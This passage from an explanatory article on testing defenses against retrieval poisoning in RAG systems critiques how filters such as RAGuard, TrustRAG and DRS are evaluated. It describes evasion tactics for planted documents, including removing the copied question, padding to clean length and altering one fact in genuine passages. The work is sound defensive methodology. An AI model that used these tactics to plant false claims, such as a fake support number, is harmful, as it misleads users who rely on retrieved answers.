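Of the 21 evaluations, eight report the false-positive rate at the threshold the defense would use, and twelve do not. The twelve appear to include one that gives only a partial rate and one that gives only the rate its developers intended. The remaining evaluation tests RobustRAG, which combines separate answers instead of blocking documents. The planted text contains the question in eight of the 21 evaluations, and only three of those report a false-positive rate.

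These omissions don't prove that the defenses fail. A filter tested only on documents with a copied question might also catch documents without one, but its published results don't cover that case. Kumar and Sahaym's classification may also contain errors, especially where they relied only on a paper's description.

### Six reporting rules

Kumar and Sahaym propose six rules for testing filters:

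1. Describe the planted text as the attack inserts it, including how much of it contains the question and how its length compares with clean text. PoisonedRAG's public archive stores only the false passages, and its code adds the questions later. Two teams can therefore use the same archive but test very different documents.
2. Remove at least two giveaways, one at a time, and report the changes that had no effect. Matching the length of clean documents defeated Kumar and Sahaym's filter on the medical corpus but raised its miss rate by only 1 percentage point on the financial one. Removing the question had almost the opposite effect, so either test alone would have been misleading. Tests that add padding also need a version with meaningless filler, to separate the effect of length from that of content.
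3. Report the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use, as well as AUROC. AUROC can't distinguish a bad threshold from a filter that no longer recognises planted text. The intended false-positive rate isn't enough either. The filter DRS aimed to block 1% of clean documents but blocked 10.3% on average over the four corpora.
4. Report how many different scores the filter gives. If every clean document scores 0.01 and every planted one 0.99, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 block the same documents, and the test can't show which threshold is better.
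5. Compare filters at the same false-positive rate, or by the total cost of their errors. An early version of Kumar and Sahaym's own test showed DRS missing almost no planted medical documents, but only because a mistake in their setup made it block 94.5% of the clean ones. After they corrected the mistake, it blocked 3.5% of the clean documents and missed 70% of the planted ones.
6. For every attack that gets past a filter, report whether the retriever still returns the document and whether the false claim is intact.

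For filters that give probabilities, the third rule also requires the calibration error, which measures how far those probabilities are from the actual rates of poisoning. If a filter gives each of 100 documents a 10% chance of being poisoned, about ten of them should be. Researchers should measure this error on a test set with the share of planted documents they expect in use. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their filter on sets in which 34% of the documents were planted, but the share in their tests ranged from 9% to 75%.

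The fourth rule may miss the problem it is meant to reveal. On the medical corpus, Kumar and Sahaym's filter gave 397 different scores, but none fell between the thresholds they were comparing. Counting the documents between the thresholds would be a better check.

Comparing filters by cost requires the operator to decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that admitting a poisoned document does ρ times as much harm as blocking a clean one, and that the filter gives a document a probability p of being poisoned. The expected harm is then p × ρ if the filter admits the document and 1 − p if it blocks it. Blocking is the better choice when

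p × ρ ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

If the router company considers a false phone number 19 times as harmful as a lost wiki page, it should block any document with at least a 0.05 probability of containing a false number. This threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate.

### When evasion counts

A planted document counts as evading a filter only if the filter admits it, the retriever still returns it, and it still makes the false claim. An attacker can easily meet one of these conditions by giving up another. A soup recipe would pass a filter on the router wiki, but the retriever wouldn't return it for a question about support. An edit that replaced the false phone number with the real one might also pass, but the document would no longer harm anyone.

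The miss rate covers only the third condition, because researchers calculate it from the documents that the system retrieved. If the false claim is intact, the share of planted documents that reach the generator is

share reaching the generator = share still retrieved × miss rate

The table applies this to Kumar and Sahaym's filter. In the first three rows, the planted documents are genuine passages with one fact changed and their length adjusted. In the last row, they are ordinary planted documents without the question, padded to the length of clean documents.

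| Planted documents | Still retrieved | Miss rate | Reach the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, altered genuine passages | 86.2% | 94.8% | 82% |
| Medical, altered genuine passages | 95.8% | 100% | 96% |
| Legal, altered genuine passages | 75.7% | 49.7% | 38% |
| Medical, question removed and padding added | 18% | 100% | 18% |

The filter has a higher miss rate in the last row than in the first, but only 18% of the planted documents reach the generator, compared with 82% in the first row. This drop occurs because the attacker's changes made most of the planted documents too hard to retrieve. The filter did not contribute to it, since it caught none of the documents that were retrieved.

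These percentages are shares of planted documents, not of questions. If an attacker plants five documents for a question and each has an independent 18% chance of reaching the generator, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.82⁵, or 63%. Documents about the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure is probably lower. A report should also give the share of questions for which at least one planted document reached the generator.

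A planted document that reaches the generator must still change the answer. If 82% of the documents reach the generator and half of those change the answer, the attack succeeds 41% of the time with one document per question. Kumar and Sahaym provide little evidence about how often documents change the answer. They tested this only for the basic planted documents, using a language model with only half a billion parameters, and the attack succeeded 15% of the time.

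### What false positives cost ordinary users

The false-positive rate affects every question, including those that nobody is attacking. Averaged over Kumar and Sahaym's four corpora, it was 0.098 for their version of RAGuard and 0.244 for the clustering stage of TrustRAG. If a system retrieves ten clean documents, the expected losses per question are:

- RAGuard: 10 × 0.098 = 0.98, or about one document
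- TrustRAG's clustering stage: 10 × 0.244 = 2.44 documents

Corpora vary widely around the average. The clustering stage would remove about one clean document for every seven medical questions, but nearly seven clean documents for every financial question.

A filter with a 9.8% false-positive rate removes about one legitimate document in ten. That may do no harm if the other nine contain the same answer, but if only one document answers the question, the generator would be left without it about one time in ten.

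Because attacks are rare, nearly all the documents that a filter blocks may be clean. Suppose the router assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and retrieves ten documents for each, and ten of those 100,000 documents are planted. At a false-positive rate of 9.8%, the filter blocks about 9,800 clean documents and at most ten planted ones. Nobody could review all the blocked documents by hand, so the company would have to accept losing the clean ones or choose a higher threshold.

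### When there is time for only a few tests

A company with a small budget should first run the filter on its own corpus with ordinary questions and no attack. This shows how many documents the filter removes and whether the answers get worse. If the loss is too great, the company can reject the filter without further testing.

The next test should use the simplest attack that the specification allows. For the router company, that means changing one fact in genuine wiki pages, adding the pages to a copy of the wiki and asking the assistant how to reach support. The company should try one planted page, then five. If the filter admits the pages and the assistant repeats the false phone number, there is little point in developing a more sophisticated attack. If the filter blocks them, the company should try more sophisticated attacks, because one failure is weak evidence that others will fail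 too.

Standard attacks from published code are less useful as a first test, because the planted text may contain the target question. The company can still use them to check whether the filter works at all. If it does, it can count the copied questions and compare the lengths in a few minutes.

With limited time, it is usually better to test more questions than to plant more documents for each. Five documents about one question are not five independent tests. Eleven of the 21 evaluations in Kumar and Sahaym's survey used 100 target questions per dataset. If an attack fails on all n questions, the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result (at the usual 95% level) is the value of p for which

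(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 100 questions, p is about 3%, and for 40 it is about 7%. Zero successes in 40 attempts therefore don't justify claiming that the attack never works, and the result applies only to the kind of attack tested.

A test need not require much computing power. Kumar and Sahaym's main comparison of ten defenses on four corpora took about 36 hours of processor time on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. Reading the assistant's answers takes longer, but a company can read only the answers to questions where a mistake would do the most harm. For some of these questions, avoiding the risk may be easier than testing for it. The router company, for example, could take its phone number from a page that only employees can edit.
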